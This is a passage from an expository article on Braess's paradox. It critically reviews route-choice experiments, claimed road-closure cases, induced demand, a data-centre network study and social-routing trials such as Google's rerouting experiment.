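The 180 participants played in ten groups, for 60 rounds with the shortcuts and then 60 without. In five groups, players saw how many people had taken each route and the payoff on each. In the other five, they saw only how many others had taken their own route and what they had earned. The experimenters banned communication so that reputation would not affect the results.

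The table gives average earnings per round while the shortcuts were open.

| Rounds | Players saw all routes | Players saw only their own route |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| 11–20 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| 21–30 | 57.2 | 64.9 |
| 31–40 | 54.8 | 63.8 |
| 41–50 | 50.8 | 56.3 |
| 51–60 | 54.4 | 55.4 |

Earnings fell towards the equilibrium of 50 under both conditions. In the last ten rounds, an average of 15.8 of the 18 players took a shortcut in the groups that saw everything, and 14.9 in the groups that saw only their own route. Gisches and Rapoport emphasise the similarity because drivers on the road usually see only the traffic around them.

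The groups with less information moved more slowly, and so earned 11.3% more over the 60 rounds. They also earned 2.8% more in the rounds without shortcuts, when the equilibrium was already the best outcome and restraint could gain nothing, so greater restraint may not explain their advantage. The test that found these differences highly significant treated all 180 participants as independent, although each had played with 17 others. With only five groups per condition, the evidence that less information helps is weaker than it looks.

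A minority of players kept using the old routes to the end. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that some may have been trying to signal to the others to do the same. Repeated play can in theory sustain a better outcome when players see what others do, but none of the ten groups reached one. Gisches and Rapoport suspect that the groups were too large, there were too few rounds, or both.

In *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, Mak, Seale and colleagues (2018) let some participants choose in turn, so that later players could see earlier choices. Their network combined links that slow down with congestion and links whose cost is split among users, so each user pays less when more people take those shared links. The paradox appeared both when players chose in turn and when they chose at the same time.

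### Comparison with others

In the pilot study *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic*, Romano, Mosso and Merlone (2016) found that people cooperated more when they could not compare themselves with others. The researchers told 260 students in Turin that they were playing in groups of 8, but each student actually played against choices programmed in advance. The network had the same links as the one for the 37 business students, and the trip took 40 minutes without the shortcut and 49 when everyone used it. Each student played eight rounds without the shortcut and eight with it, and the points they earned improved their chance of winning a kilogram of chocolate.

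The experimenters varied three things:

- whether the programmed players avoided the shortcut completely or used it as often as real people had in earlier sessions;
- whether students saw everyone's travel times or only their own;
- whether they saw how many players took each route.

Students who saw only their own times took the shortcut less often than those who saw everyone's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). Romano and colleagues attribute this to social comparison. A student who sees that others got home sooner may take the shortcut to catch up, even if that slows the group.

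When the programmed players avoided the shortcut, students tended to use it more, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Seeing how the other players had divided among the routes strengthened this tendency. Romano and colleagues had hoped that people would conform to a cooperative majority, but concluded that conformity does not work where a person can do best by going against the majority.

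The incentives alone could produce this result. Taking the shortcut saves a player 12 minutes if everyone else avoids it, but only 3 if everyone else takes it. A selfish student therefore gains four times as much from the shortcut when the other players are considerate, and he can infer this when he sees that nobody uses it. The experiment cannot separate a competitive reaction to other people's kindness from an ordinary response to a faster road.

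The study was also small for its design, with about 32 students in each of its eight conditions. Romano and colleagues estimated that a full test would need about 220, and they warn that the effect of seeing others' times might shrink in a larger sample. The programmed players could not respond to what a student did, so considerate students could not encourage others to be considerate too.

### What this means for a reputational penalty

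Neither experiment put players' reputations at stake under their own names. Gisches and Rapoport's participants saw only totals for each route, so nobody could tell who had taken a shortcut. Romano and colleagues' students sat in separate cubicles and played against fictitious opponents. The experiments therefore did not test the penalty p, including the case in which it fades as the shortcut becomes common.

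These experiments show that visibility without disapproval does not keep players off the shortcut. When players could see that the shortcut was quick but not who was using it, they moved onto it at least as fast as they did without that information. A town that published travel times through the tunnel without identifying drivers would encourage people to use it. Other people's good behaviour also did not restrain players who faced no disapproval for taking advantage of it.

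An experimenter could test a reputational penalty by showing each player's name next to the route they chose, ideally among people who will meet again. The penalty would have to be large. On the 18-player network, a player saves 110 points by taking the shortcut when nobody else does, and 30 when everyone does. Disapproval would therefore have to be worth at least 30 points to keep any player off the shortcut, and 110 to keep everyone off.

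Participants respond to a monetary penalty of known size. Hartman gave groups of 18 a choice between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 minutes plus 1 for each person on it. Participants lost 10 points for each minute of travel. With no toll, 11 people should take the bridge, which is then no faster than the highway. A toll of 60 points, worth 6 minutes, should reduce this to 5, which minimizes total travel time. Hartman found that the toll came very close to producing this result. People who treat a fee as extra minutes might treat lost esteem the same way, but participants can see a toll on the screen, whereas they would have to guess what their neighbours think of them.

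### Taking turns

When only two drivers use Pigou's roads, they can do better than the equilibrium without any penalty by taking turns on the second road. If both take it every day, each needs 60 minutes. If they alternate, each needs 60 minutes one day and 30 the next, an average of 45. Helbing and co-authors reported in 2005 that pairs who play a route-choice game repeatedly can learn to take turns like this. Each player notices at once if the other breaks the arrangement, because his own trip takes twice as long and only the other player could have caused the delay.

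Larger groups lose both advantages. Hartman points out that everyone would be better off if a different set of drivers took the congested road each day, but that anyone would gain by also taking it when it wasn't their turn. On his roads, if 5 people a day took the bridge, the average trip would fall from 20 minutes to 18.3. There are 8,568 ways to choose 5 people out of 18, and players who cannot talk have no way to agree on a rota. If a sixth person crossed, the other five would each lose a minute without knowing who had caused it. Dal Forno and Merlone report the 2006 Hong Kong experiment's conclusion that altruism, reciprocity and punishment work well between two players but quickly become less effective as the group grows.

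Drivers in Braess's network have little need to take turns using the tunnel. If the 4,000 drivers took turns perfectly, each would use it every eighth day and the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, compared with 65 if nobody ever used it. A rule against using the tunnel would therefore work almost as well, and anyone who saw a car there would know that its driver had broken the rule.

### Simulated drivers

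Several of these researchers also wrote programs that play the same games, to find out how little reasoning is enough to produce the human results. Dal Forno and Merlone asked their 37 students to explain each choice, and used the answers to design three kinds of artificial driver:

- Impulsive drivers may switch to whichever route was quickest in the last round, however small the difference.
- Proportional drivers are more likely to switch the more time they would have saved.
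- Radical drivers sometimes follow habit and sometimes act on impulse.

A population of impulsive drivers swung back and forth between the two old routes and then moved entirely onto the shortcut. Proportional drivers hardly swung, and a few never moved to the shortcut. A mixture of all three types could behave much like the students, but Dal Forno and Merlone compared the patterns by eye with a single human experiment.

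Mak and colleagues fitted a model to their participants' choices. Players in the model judge each route by what it would have cost them in the last round, give extra weight to routes that would have been cheaper, and tend to repeat their last route. In the fitted model, if all routes had cost the same, a player would be about six times as likely to repeat his last route as to pick any particular other one. The other route would have to have been about 77 points cheaper to be equally attractive, on trips that cost around 100 points. The tendency to repeat a route grew stronger in the second half of the session, which helped keep traffic near the equilibrium.

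Gisches and Rapoport's model, in which players come to prefer routes that have paid well, also followed the average traffic in their experiment, though its simulated traffic varied less from round to round. None of these models includes concern for the delay a driver causes or for what others think of the driver. A group can therefore reach the bad equilibrium without anyone calculating it or wishing the others harm.

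### What the laboratory can and cannot settle

Experimenters control the number of players, the cost functions and the information players receive. Gisches and Rapoport consider this the main advantage over field studies, where all three change at once. Experimenters can therefore test whether people reach the equilibrium that theory predicts. On Braess's network, students in the United States, Hong Kong, Japan and Italy mostly reached it, in two of the experiments after starting on the better network.

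These experiments cannot measure how often real roads have the structure that causes the paradox, because researchers choose costs and group sizes that produce it. With 10 players instead of 18, the shortcut on the standard network would have helped everyone.

The experiments also use points to represent travel time. Participants in the monitoring experiment earned an average of $15.57, plus $5 for turning up, for about 100 minutes of choosing routes. Losing a few cents a round may feel different from sitting in traffic every morning. Hartman tried to narrow this gap in the last part of his sessions by making participants wait in the laboratory for a fraction of their travel time. They could shorten the wait by paying a toll to use the bridge.

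*Exploring Braess' paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic* (2025), which combines an experiment with a model of how pedestrians choose exits and paths, suggests that the paradox may be less common outside purpose-built networks. In its case studies of crowded evacuations, the paradox did not arise if people knew the whole network. It could arise if they knew only part of it, which is more realistic for a crowd leaving an unfamiliar building. Participants in the route-choice experiments had the complete map and all the costs from the first round, but most drivers in a city have neither.

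## Observations of roads that were opened or closed

Observing the paradox outside the laboratory requires showing that the same trips take longer because an extra road is open. Cities rarely build a road, measure the harm and remove it, so in most claimed examples a city closed a road and traffic improved. Nagurney and Nagurney call these cases the "inverse" of the paradox, and note that it is hard to control demand and measure travel times on real roads.

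The most cited cases are a street in Stuttgart in the 1960s, 42nd Street in New York in 1990 and an expressway in Seoul in the 2000s. These claims go back to a mathematics book and a few newspaper and magazine articles.

### Stuttgart

The earliest known report of the Stuttgart case is in a 1969 book on graph theory by Walter Knödel, the mathematician whose seminar had prompted Braess's paper. Braess lists pages 57 to 59 of the book in his bibliography of the paradox. Murchland described the case in English in 1970, and *A paradox of congestion in a queuing network* (Cohen and Kelly, 1990), a theoretical paper, cites Knödel's pages.

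Retellings of what happened in Stuttgart disagree. According to Moreira and Zverovich's summary of Murchland, the city spent heavily on roads in its centre, but the expected improvement in traffic came only after it closed a cross-street. Nagurney and Nagurney, who trace their version to Knödel, write that the city added a street, congestion got worse, and the authorities closed the street in desperation. On their website, they write that the city tore it up. George Szpiro, who has written about the paradox for newspapers, says the episode motivated Braess's research, but Braess himself writes that he wanted to study the algorithm that Knödel had presented.

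Only the version with the new street matches Braess's example. In Murchland's version, the new roads may have done no harm, and closing the cross-street may have helped only by giving the main road longer green lights. The standard model cannot represent that gain because it ignores cross-traffic at junctions. These retellings include no travel times or traffic counts for either version, so nobody can check whether the same number of drivers made the trip before and after.

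### 42nd Street

New York's transportation commissioner, named by Tittel as Lucius Riccio, closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. People expected a historic traffic jam, but traffic flowed better than usual. The standard reference is Gina Kolata's article in the *New York Times* of 25 December 1990. According to Nagurney and Nagurney, she wrote that this may be a real example of Braess's paradox. Later writers often drop the "may". For instance, Science Norway's *Closing a road can reduce traffic* calls it one of the most famous cases of the paradox.

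Earth Day, 22 April, fell on a Sunday in 1990, so a comparison with a working day would wrongly attribute the usual drop in weekend traffic to the closure. The predictions of chaos may also have kept drivers away. Neither Nagurney and Nagurney nor Science Norway reports travel times or vehicle counts for that day. Even with good measurements, one day is too short for drivers to try other routes and settle into a new equilibrium.

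New York began a longer closure in 2009, when it turned part of Broadway in midtown Manhattan into a pedestrian plaza, and later made it permanent. *New study finds that road closures can alleviate congestion* (2019), from the US transport policy group SSTI, lists this as an example of the paradox. Nagurney and Nagurney write more cautiously that traffic improved in parts. Broadway crosses the street grid diagonally, so closing it also simplified several awkward junctions.

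### Seoul

Nagurney and Nagurney trace the Seoul case to a 2006 article by Vidal. In 1999 the city closed one of its three main traffic tunnels for maintenance, and traffic improved. Encouraged by this, planners later demolished the Cheonggyecheon expressway, a motorway leading into the centre, and traffic reportedly improved again.

Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* brought the expressway to a wider readership in February 2009. It reported that Seoul had replaced a six-lane highway with a park and that traffic flow had improved, and it quoted Anna Nagurney as saying the result was "like an inverse of Braess's paradox". The article omits travel times, trip numbers, and who measured the improvement and when. The park's reported size is also doubtful. Nagurney and Nagurney describe it as 5 miles long with an area of 1,000 acres, which would make it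 about 500 metres wide, far wider than the highway it replaced.

In July 2004, a year after the demolition began, Seoul also reorganised its bus routes, added bus lanes in the middle of major roads and linked bus and subway fares. These changes gave people a reason to leave their cars at home, so simply comparing traffic before and after cannot isolate the effect of removing the expressway.

Researchers still cite the three cities as if they were settled examples of the paradox. *TraSculptor* (2025), a paper on software for planning roads, states that the paradox has been found in all three and refers readers to Wikipedia. *Exploring the Braess Paradox* (Lassarre, Schadschneider and Tordeux, 2025) states that the paradox has been frequently documented in practice and gives the same three examples.

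### How traffic can improve without the paradox

After a road closes, people may give up a trip, travel at another hour or take a bus, as Stefan Flügel of the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics told Science Norway when he called Braess's example a bit contrived. But if drivers stay home only because the trip has become slower, they reduce the slowdown without reversing it, as with Braess's new road. Traffic speeds up only if something else reduces car trips, such as a warning, a holiday or a better bus service.

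The running example shows how such a change could mislead an observer. Suppose there are 2,900 drivers, just below the 3,000 at which the shortcut starts to lengthen trips. The trip takes 58 minutes with the shortcut open and would take 59.5 with it closed. The town closes the shortcut for a festival and warns of gridlock, and 22% of drivers stay at home. The remaining 2,262 need 56.3 minutes. The closure seems to have saved almost 2 minutes, but with the shortcut open the same 2,262 drivers would have needed only 45.2.

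When a road closes in a city with many destinations, people who depended on it may give up their trips, which frees space on the other roads they used. Speeds on the remaining roads then rise without Braess's paradox. A survey of those speeds would not count the people who no longer travel.

Trip counts therefore help to tell the explanations apart. If a closure only ended a Braess paradox, the trip would become quicker, so the number of people making it should stay the same or rise. If car trips fall while speeds rise, something besides the paradox must have reduced the trips.

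### Disappearing traffic

Car trips often fall when authorities take road space away from general traffic. *Disappearing traffic? The story so far* (Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin, 2002) collected more than 70 such cases from 11 countries. On average, traffic in the affected area, including nearby streets, fell by 21.9% of the traffic that had used the altered roads. The median was 10.6%, so a few cases with very large reductions pulled the average up. Some of the missing drivers had changed how, when or where they travelled, and others may have taken detours outside the area where traffic was counted.

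Such reductions explain why a closure often causes less chaos than people predict, but a wrong forecast is weak evidence for the paradox. If planners expect a closure to lengthen a trip from 30 minutes to 60 and it takes 32, the public may remember the closure as a success even though the trip became slower.

Sudden bridge failures are less selective evidence, because nobody chose the road in the hope of improving traffic. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the city's other bridges carried more cars over the next two years, but fewer cars crossed the river in total. The best-studied case is the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis, which collapsed on 1 August 2007 and cut the usual route of about 140,000 vehicle trips a day. Zhu, Levinson and co-authors (2010), in *The traffic and behavioral effects of the I-35W Mississippi River bridge collapse*, combined data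 from road sensors, bus passenger counts and a survey of travellers. Traffic took several weeks to settle into a new pattern, as drivers learned which routes and departure times worked. If drivers in New York adjust as slowly, the one-day closure of 42nd Street could show only their first reactions.

The famous cases are also a selected sample. Cities often close roads for repairs, parades and building work, and few people write about a closure that causes the expected jam. Even if the paradox never occurred, traffic would sometimes flow better by chance after a closure, and journalists would report those cases.

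### Induced demand and the Downs–Thomson paradox

Induced demand is the extra traffic that a new or wider road attracts. Veitch Lister's *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, an article by a modeller at a transport consultancy, calls it a mistake to explain this traffic by Braess's paradox, as people often do. Induced traffic comes from people who move their trips back into the rush hour, give up the bus or bicycle, travel to more distant places or arrive from outside the area. In Braess's model, the same drivers make the same trips and only their routes change. Another difference is that new road space fills up most readily where congestion is severe, while Braess's new road does harm only at intermediate levels of traffic.

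Another objection in the article is that the congestible links in Braess's network clog ten times as easily as the others, when a factor of two or three would be more realistic. Changing the travel time on the slow links from 50 + x to 50 + 5x makes the factor two, and the paradox still occurs. By the formula in the section on the proof, the new road then does harm between about 3 and 16 units of traffic, a wider range than the original 2.58 to 8.89, but the largest slowdown shrinks from 23% to 12%.

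The Downs–Thomson paradox, named after Anthony Downs and J. M. Thomson, involves both roads and public transport. A wider road draws passengers off the trains, so the operator runs fewer trains and the train trip gets longer. Traffic settles when the trip takes equally long by car and by train, so both can end up slower than before.

Suppose 4,000 commuters can drive, which takes 20 + drivers/50 minutes, or go by train, which takes 70 − passengers/200 minutes because busier lines have more frequent trains. At equilibrium, 2,000 people use each and every trip takes 60 minutes. If the town widens the road, driving takes 20 + drivers/75 minutes. At the new equilibrium, 3,600 people drive, 400 take the train, and every trip takes 68 minutes.

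| | Braess's paradox | Downs–Thomson paradox | Induced demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people change | route | means of transport | whether, when, where and how they travel |
| Cars after the new road opens | same number | more | more |
| Why the trip gets no quicker | drivers crowd onto shared links | public transport gets worse | new trips fill the road |

Lassarre and colleagues draw the line in the same place: demand for the road grows in the Downs–Thomson case and stays constant in Braess's.

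The commuter example in reverse could explain what happened in Seoul. Narrowing the road again would cut everyone's trip from 68 minutes to 60, and 1,600 people would switch to the train. Car trips would get quicker after the city removed road space, as the paradox predicts. An observer would need counts of cars and train passengers to tell that people had switched.

### Looking for the paradox in traffic data

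Some recent work looks for the paradox in traffic records instead of collecting stories. *Less is More*, a Princeton project from April 2026, uses data from Calgary. It models the city's roads as a directed graph, a set of junctions joined by one-way links, with a travel time for each link. Traffic data can make such a model more realistic than one based on speed limits and lane counts. But records made while a road is open do not show how drivers would spread out if it closed. Researchers must still calculate that, as they did for Boston and Sioux Falls, so the result is a prediction until the city closes the road.

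Researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics told Science Norway that the paradox has almost never appeared in their traffic simulations. The exception was in the early 1990s, when they simulated an extra lane on the E18 road in Oslo, to follow the new Granfoss tunnels. The model predicted that the lane would slow drivers down, because too many of them would choose the same road. Flügel added that his colleagues have never searched for the paradox, so they may have missed other cases.

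### Fewer paths in a data centre

Engineers can rewire a computer network and compare its performance under similar work, which is much harder to do with a city's roads. *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, 2026) reports such a change in a cluster of about a thousand GPUs (the chips that run AI models) serving the language model GLM-5.1. In the original network, each pair of GPUs could exchange data over many equally short paths. A fixed rule, called a hash, assigned each stream of data to one of them without regard to congestion. The replacement, ZCube, removes the top layer of switches and gives each pair a single path.

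Over several weeks on one cluster, with the same GPUs and software, network hardware cost 33% less and the GPUs did 15% more work. The wait for the first piece of an answer, measured at the slowest 1% of requests, fell by 40.6%.

The explanation for the gain rests on proofs and a simulation. Chen observed that a few links in the old network were constantly overloaded while others were idle, but has not yet published link-by-link measurements from before and after the change. In a simulated network of 128 GPUs, with a quarter of them sending data to the rest, the busiest link carried 4.5 times the average load in the old design and 1.33 times in ZCube. With eight large streams between random GPUs, the busiest link carried about 9 times the average load in both designs.

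Chen attributes both this result and Braess's paradox to routing that ignores congestion, but states that the data centre does not show the paradox in the strict sense. The two cases differ more than that comparison suggests, because Braess's drivers do respond to congestion and ignore only the delay they cause others. The hash never reacts to congestion at all, so the traffic never moves towards an equilibrium. Besides removing paths, ZCube connects each GPU to two switches in a pattern that spreads the traffic of neighbouring GPUs across the network. Chen acknowledges that a single path would not be enough on its own, since a simple chain of switches also has only one path between any two points and would perform badly.

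The evidence is more direct in physical networks where engineers control the total flow. Moreira and Zverovich cite a 2022 experiment by Schäfer and others that demonstrated the paradox in a laboratory-scale power grid. Electric current follows physical laws instead of choosing a route, so the experiment confirms the mathematics of the network but does not show how drivers behave.

### How to settle a real case

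A convincing study would open and close the same road several times while nothing else changed. A town could put a barrier on a shortcut suspected of slowing traffic and randomly choose which months to close it. Each period should last much longer than the several weeks traffic in Minneapolis took to settle. The number of periods would matter more than the number of cars, because all drivers in any one month share the same weather, school holidays and roadworks.

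Researchers would need to record door-to-door travel times on every route between the same places. They would also need to count bus and train passengers, and cars on a ring wide enough to catch detours, at all hours of the day. A similar district with no closure would show what would have happened anyway.

They should also write down beforehand how closing the road will change traffic on each link and at what hours it will shorten trips. In the 4,000-driver example, closing the shortcut should halve the traffic on each congestible link and bring traffic to the empty 45-minute links. It should also shorten the trip at rush hour but lengthen it when only 2,000 people drive. If all of this happened with the same number of drivers as before, there would be little need for the rival explanations.

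Predictions for heavy traffic need some care, because simulations by Lassarre and colleagues departed from the standard results on very congested roads when drivers chose their routes in real time, as if following a navigation app. A town that does not want to install a barrier could start by studying closures it has already planned. Maintenance like the 1999 work in Seoul's tunnel gives researchers a closure and a reopening to observe at no extra cost, if they start counting traffic before the work begins.

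## Surveys and trials of routes chosen for the common good

In the 4,000-driver example, a driver who avoids the shortcut alone loses 5 minutes, and one who avoids it when everyone else does gives up a 25-minute saving. Researchers have asked drivers whether they would accept such losses for other people's sake, and have sent some on real detours. In what they call social routing, an app or a road authority advises some drivers to take a slightly longer route so that traffic as a whole moves better or a neighbourhood gets less of it.

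### What drivers say and what they do

The Dutch touring club ANWB asked 500 panel members whether motorists should make a short detour once a week. Six in ten were willing in principle to drive a slightly longer route, according to TU Delft's *How do Royal Dutch Touring Club ANWB panellists feel about social routing*. Willingness falls as the detour grows. Mariotte, Leclercq and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, surveyed people about routes on a real network. Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, report that about 80% of those respondents accepted a trip 10% longer than the quickest. The share fell almost linearly as trips got longer, then dropped sharply once they were more than 30% longer.

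Vosough and Roncoli also describe a 2018 study by Ringhand and Vollrath, in which drivers chose between a main road with a traffic light and an alternative without one. When the two routes took equally long, 60% of drivers followed advice to take the alternative. When the alternative took longer by the length of the red light, only 20% did. Since 40% ignored the advice even when following it would not have delayed them, drivers who refuse a detour are not always being selfish.

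Van Essen and others, whose 2020 study Vosough and Roncoli use for comparison, examined both what people said they would do and what they did. They asked 211 people to imagine a 28-minute commute and a message from the road authority suggesting a route 3 or 7 minutes longer, to relieve congestion, improve safety or cut emissions. People agreed to take the longer route in 46% of their answers.

The researchers then recruited 28 commuters in Enschede, in the Netherlands, whose phones recorded their trips for five weeks in early 2017. Each working morning, the commuters received route advice before they set out. On two days a week the advice was to take a detour to relieve congestion, and on the other days it was to take their usual route.

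| Advice | Took the usual route | Took the detour | Took another route | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 88% | 3% | 8% | 153 |
| Detour | 59% | 31% | 10% | 116 |

The 88% mostly reflects habit. The 3% matters more because it is the share of these commuters who took the detour without being asked. Asking them raised that share by about 28 percentage points.

Comparing 46% with 31% understates the gap between what people say and what they do, because people in the survey agreed 57% of the time when the kinds of message and the purpose matched those in the trial. Agreeing in a survey takes no effort, and an imaginary commute leaves out what drivers know about their own. When 22 of the Enschede commuters were asked about their own trip at least a month beforehand, 41% said they would take the detour, which is not significantly different from 31% in such a small group. Those who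 had said yes took it 56% of the times the app advised it, compared with 17% for the others.

After each trip, the app asked the commuters for their main reason. Some who refused the detour saw no heavy traffic on their usual route, expected the detour to be busy too, or doubted that one driver would make a difference. Only 3 of the 13 who explained a refusal said the detour took too long, and nobody said they did not want to help. That last result is weak evidence, because the commuters were reporting to researchers who could see their routes. Being watched may also have raised the 31%.

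Vosough and Roncoli found a larger gap between what drivers said and what they did in Helsinki and Amsterdam in 2021. They surveyed 66 drivers, 36 of whom then used a navigation app that offered the fastest route alongside one avoiding certain neighbourhoods or school zones. In the survey, 98% said they would add at least 2 minutes to a 20-minute trip for either purpose. On real trips, drivers chose the longer route 49% of the time to spare neighbourhoods and 44% of the time to avoid schools. Real detours were often longer than 2 minutes, but this explains only part of the gap, because even when the detour added at most 10% to the trip, as in the survey, drivers took it 57% of the time for neighbourhoods and 60% for schools.

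These drivers were volunteers, so a whole town might comply less. Their detours in Enschede also added only 2 to 7 minutes. In Braess's network, if 31% of the 4,000 drivers avoided the shortcut, the average trip would fall from 80 minutes to 71, but those drivers would each need 11 minutes more than the rest. If all 4,000 drivers were willing to lose up to 7 minutes, only 400 would avoid the shortcut before the loss exceeded that, and the average would fall only to 76.7 minutes.

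### What other drivers do, and what a reward adds

People may be more willing to take a detour if they know that most others do. Vosough and Roncoli tested this in their survey by adding different information to a message about keeping traffic out of residential areas. The table shows how much extra time drivers said they would accept on a 20-minute trip.

| Added to the message | Would accept 5 minutes or more | Would accept 8 minutes |
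|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 6% |
| 50% of drivers asked had complied | 61% | 8% |
| 70% had complied | 59% | 11% |
| 90% had complied | 65% | 15% |
| 10 points, worth €2 in city activities | 78% | 30% |
| €1 in cash | 83% | 33% |

Of the three messages about other drivers, only the 90% one did better than the plain message in their statistical model, and only just (p = 0.05). Both rewards had more than twice its effect. In a survey by Van Essen and others, a message about other people's choices did no better than one that stressed the detour's advantages or one that explained why the detour mattered.

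Telling drivers what other drivers do shows them what is normal without revealing any individual's choice. A trial of such messages can therefore test whether people like to follow a norm, but not whether they fear for their reputation if they break it.

No road trial tested the rewards this way. The app in Helsinki and Amsterdam only thanked drivers privately when they arrived after a detour. It thanked every driver who took the detour, so nobody can tell whether the thanks made a difference.

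In 2014, Djavadian and others used a driving simulator to test rewards for following route advice. Drivers earned points that they could spend on features of a navigation app, and between 21% and 28% followed the advice. Vosough and Roncoli cite the experiment as evidence that rewards help, because drivers complied more with rewards than with information alone. Van Essen and others drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because their own commuters complied at a similar rate without any reward. The two studies are too small to settle the matter, with 25 people in the simulator and 28 on real commutes. Vosough and Roncoli add that paying people to drive a longer route can also attract people who would not otherwise have driven.

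### A sacrifice or a fair share

Szep, van den Berg and colleagues (2023), in *Give and take*, studied how moral motives affect the decision to join such a scheme. In March 2021 they asked 786 Dutch car commuters to imagine that a social routing scheme already existed. Each person said yes or no to 16 versions of it, which differed in four ways:

- the commuter would take the longer route on 2 or 4 days out of 10;
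- it would add 3 or 7 minutes;
- the commuter's participation would save all road users a total of 40 or 75 minutes over the ten days;
- 20% or 80% of other road users took part.

About half of the commuters read a sacrifice version of the scheme's description, which mentioned no benefit to them. The others read a collective-good version, in which the scheme had already made their usual trip quicker and left participants better off overall. In that version, anyone who stayed out would be benefiting from other people's detours.

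The two versions were about equally popular. Depending on the details, the predicted share of people willing to join ranged from 31% to 75% for the sacrifice version and from 36% to 74% for the collective-good version. Longer and more frequent detours made people less willing to join, though extra minutes mattered less in the collective-good version.

The time saved for others had no detectable effect on commuters' willingness to help. This fits poorly with the altruism weight, because a driver who counts a fixed share of the delay he causes should be more willing to help when he saves others 75 minutes than when he saves them 40. The commuters' answers fit better with a driver who is willing to lose a few minutes for a good cause regardless of how much time that saves others.

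Raising other people's participation from 20% to 80% increased the predicted share of joiners by 6 to 8 percentage points. In Szep and colleagues' simplest model, this rise in participation has about the same effect as shortening each detour by 1.1 minutes in the sacrifice version and 1.5 minutes in the collective-good version. The effect could reflect respect for a norm, a wish to return a favour or a belief that popular schemes work. Even if it were all due to the norm, it would be well short of the 5 minutes needed to move the first driver off the shortcut in the 4,000-driver example.

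Two weeks later, the same people filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard set of 30 questions about what matters to them in judging right and wrong. Commuters who scored very high on care for others were more willing to join the sacrifice version, by as much as if each detour were about 2 minutes shorter. Those who scored very high on fairness were more willing to join the collective-good version, though this effect was a little smaller. People who put loyalty to their own group first were less willing to join the collective-good version, perhaps because other drivers are strangers to them.

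Szep and colleagues conclude that a sacrifice appeals to care and a collective good appeals to fairness. The evidence for the fairness claim is thin. Fairness also had a positive, though not significant, effect in the sacrifice version, and its estimated effects in the two versions differ by only about half the standard error of the difference. For care, the difference is almost twice its standard error, which is close to significant.

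The commuters also rated their reasons right after answering, and these ratings showed a clearer contrast between the two versions. Those who gave more weight to not free-riding on other people's contributions were more likely to join the collective-good version, but not clearly more likely to join the sacrifice version. However, people may have picked reasons to fit the answers they had just given.

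Szep and colleagues expect a sacrifice scheme to lose participants over time. When some tire of it and leave, the others must make more detours to achieve the same effect and see fewer people taking part, so more of them leave. They expect the collective-good scheme to last longer, partly because people would disapprove more of a free rider than of someone who declines to be generous. Such disapproval amounts to a reputational penalty, but the survey did not test it. Nobody else learned what a commuter had answered, and no version of the scheme offered public recognition or threatened disapproval.

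A collective-good scheme has to deliver the benefit drivers are promised, which is hard for a traffic authority to guarantee on most networks. Braess's network is an exception, because if everyone stays off the shortcut, each trip takes 65 minutes instead of 80. The town could truthfully promise every driver a shorter trip.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

An app can also redirect drivers without asking them to give anything up. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment that Google ran in 10 major US cities. Google Maps penalized roughly 100 regularly congested road segments in each city when choosing routes, so it sent drivers around them if another route took a similar time. Each city as a whole alternated from day to day between this method and the ordinary algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the trips observed got different advice.

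| Roads | Median change with the modified routing |
|---|---|
| Targeted segments, speed | about +2% |
| Targeted segments, fuel use | −0.5% to −1% |
| All affected segments, speed | about +0.35% |
| All affected segments at the busiest times, speed | about +0.5% |

Speed was bound to rise on the targeted segments if drivers left them. The 0.35% figure is more important because it includes the roads that took the extra traffic. In Atlanta, the modified routing moved traffic off the central highway and onto many other roads, mostly around the edge of the region, and each gained only a little traffic.

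The alternating days make this much stronger evidence than the stories about closed roads. Each city was compared with itself repeatedly, so a holiday or bad weather is unlikely to explain the result. Because the whole city switched at once, the results also include the benefit to drivers who don't use the app. If Google had rerouted randomly chosen trips on the same day, the other drivers would have benefited from the clearer roads too, and the comparison would have missed much of the gain.

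The press described the experiment less favorably. Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, on the conservative site RedState, objected that drivers had not agreed to it, though he accepted that congestion had improved. His headline and that of Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) both describe the routes as longer, while Arora and Kreidieh write only of similar travel times. Both descriptions can be right, because when the app makes some roads look worse, it will sometimes recommend a route that it would otherwise have ranked second, and that route may be slightly slower.

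The penalty that the app added to a segment works like a toll or a loss of reputation in the earlier calculations, except that the app used it to choose routes and drivers did not feel it. Drivers did not choose to help others, and nobody could judge them by their routes. The experiment therefore supports coordinating routes centrally, but it provides no evidence of what drivers would do to protect their reputations.

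Switching every day also hides how other drivers would respond in the long run. With 6,000 drivers in the running example, all three routes are in use and take 90 minutes. If an app moved 600 drivers from the shortcut to the old routes, traffic would improve at first. But the shortcut would then be quicker than the old routes, so 600 other drivers would eventually switch to it, and every trip would take 90 minutes again. The gain would last only if the app kept more than 3,000 drivers on the old routes. Traffic took weeks to settle after the Minneapolis bridge collapse, so a single day of modified routing would mostly show the initial improvement.

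### Credit for taking the slow road

A town could also keep a record of who has taken the slow route and let those drivers use the fast one later. *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (Salazar, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2020) models such a scheme for commuters who choose each day between two roads. Drivers earn credit, which the paper calls Karma, on the slow road and spend it on the fast one. They cannot buy or sell it, or go into debt.

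To keep the total amount of credit constant, drivers on the fast road must together pay as much as drivers on the slow road together earn. On Pigou's two roads, the system optimum puts half of the drivers on each, so each driver should pay one credit to take the fast road and earn one for taking the slow road. Salazar and colleagues proved that, with prices set this way, traffic converges to the optimum however much credit each driver starts with.

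In the model, the urgency of a driver's trip varies from day to day. Each driver wants to end the week with a certain amount of credit, so if he takes the fast road today, he must take the slow one an extra time later that week. He therefore takes the fast road when today's trip is more urgent than average, provided he has enough credit.

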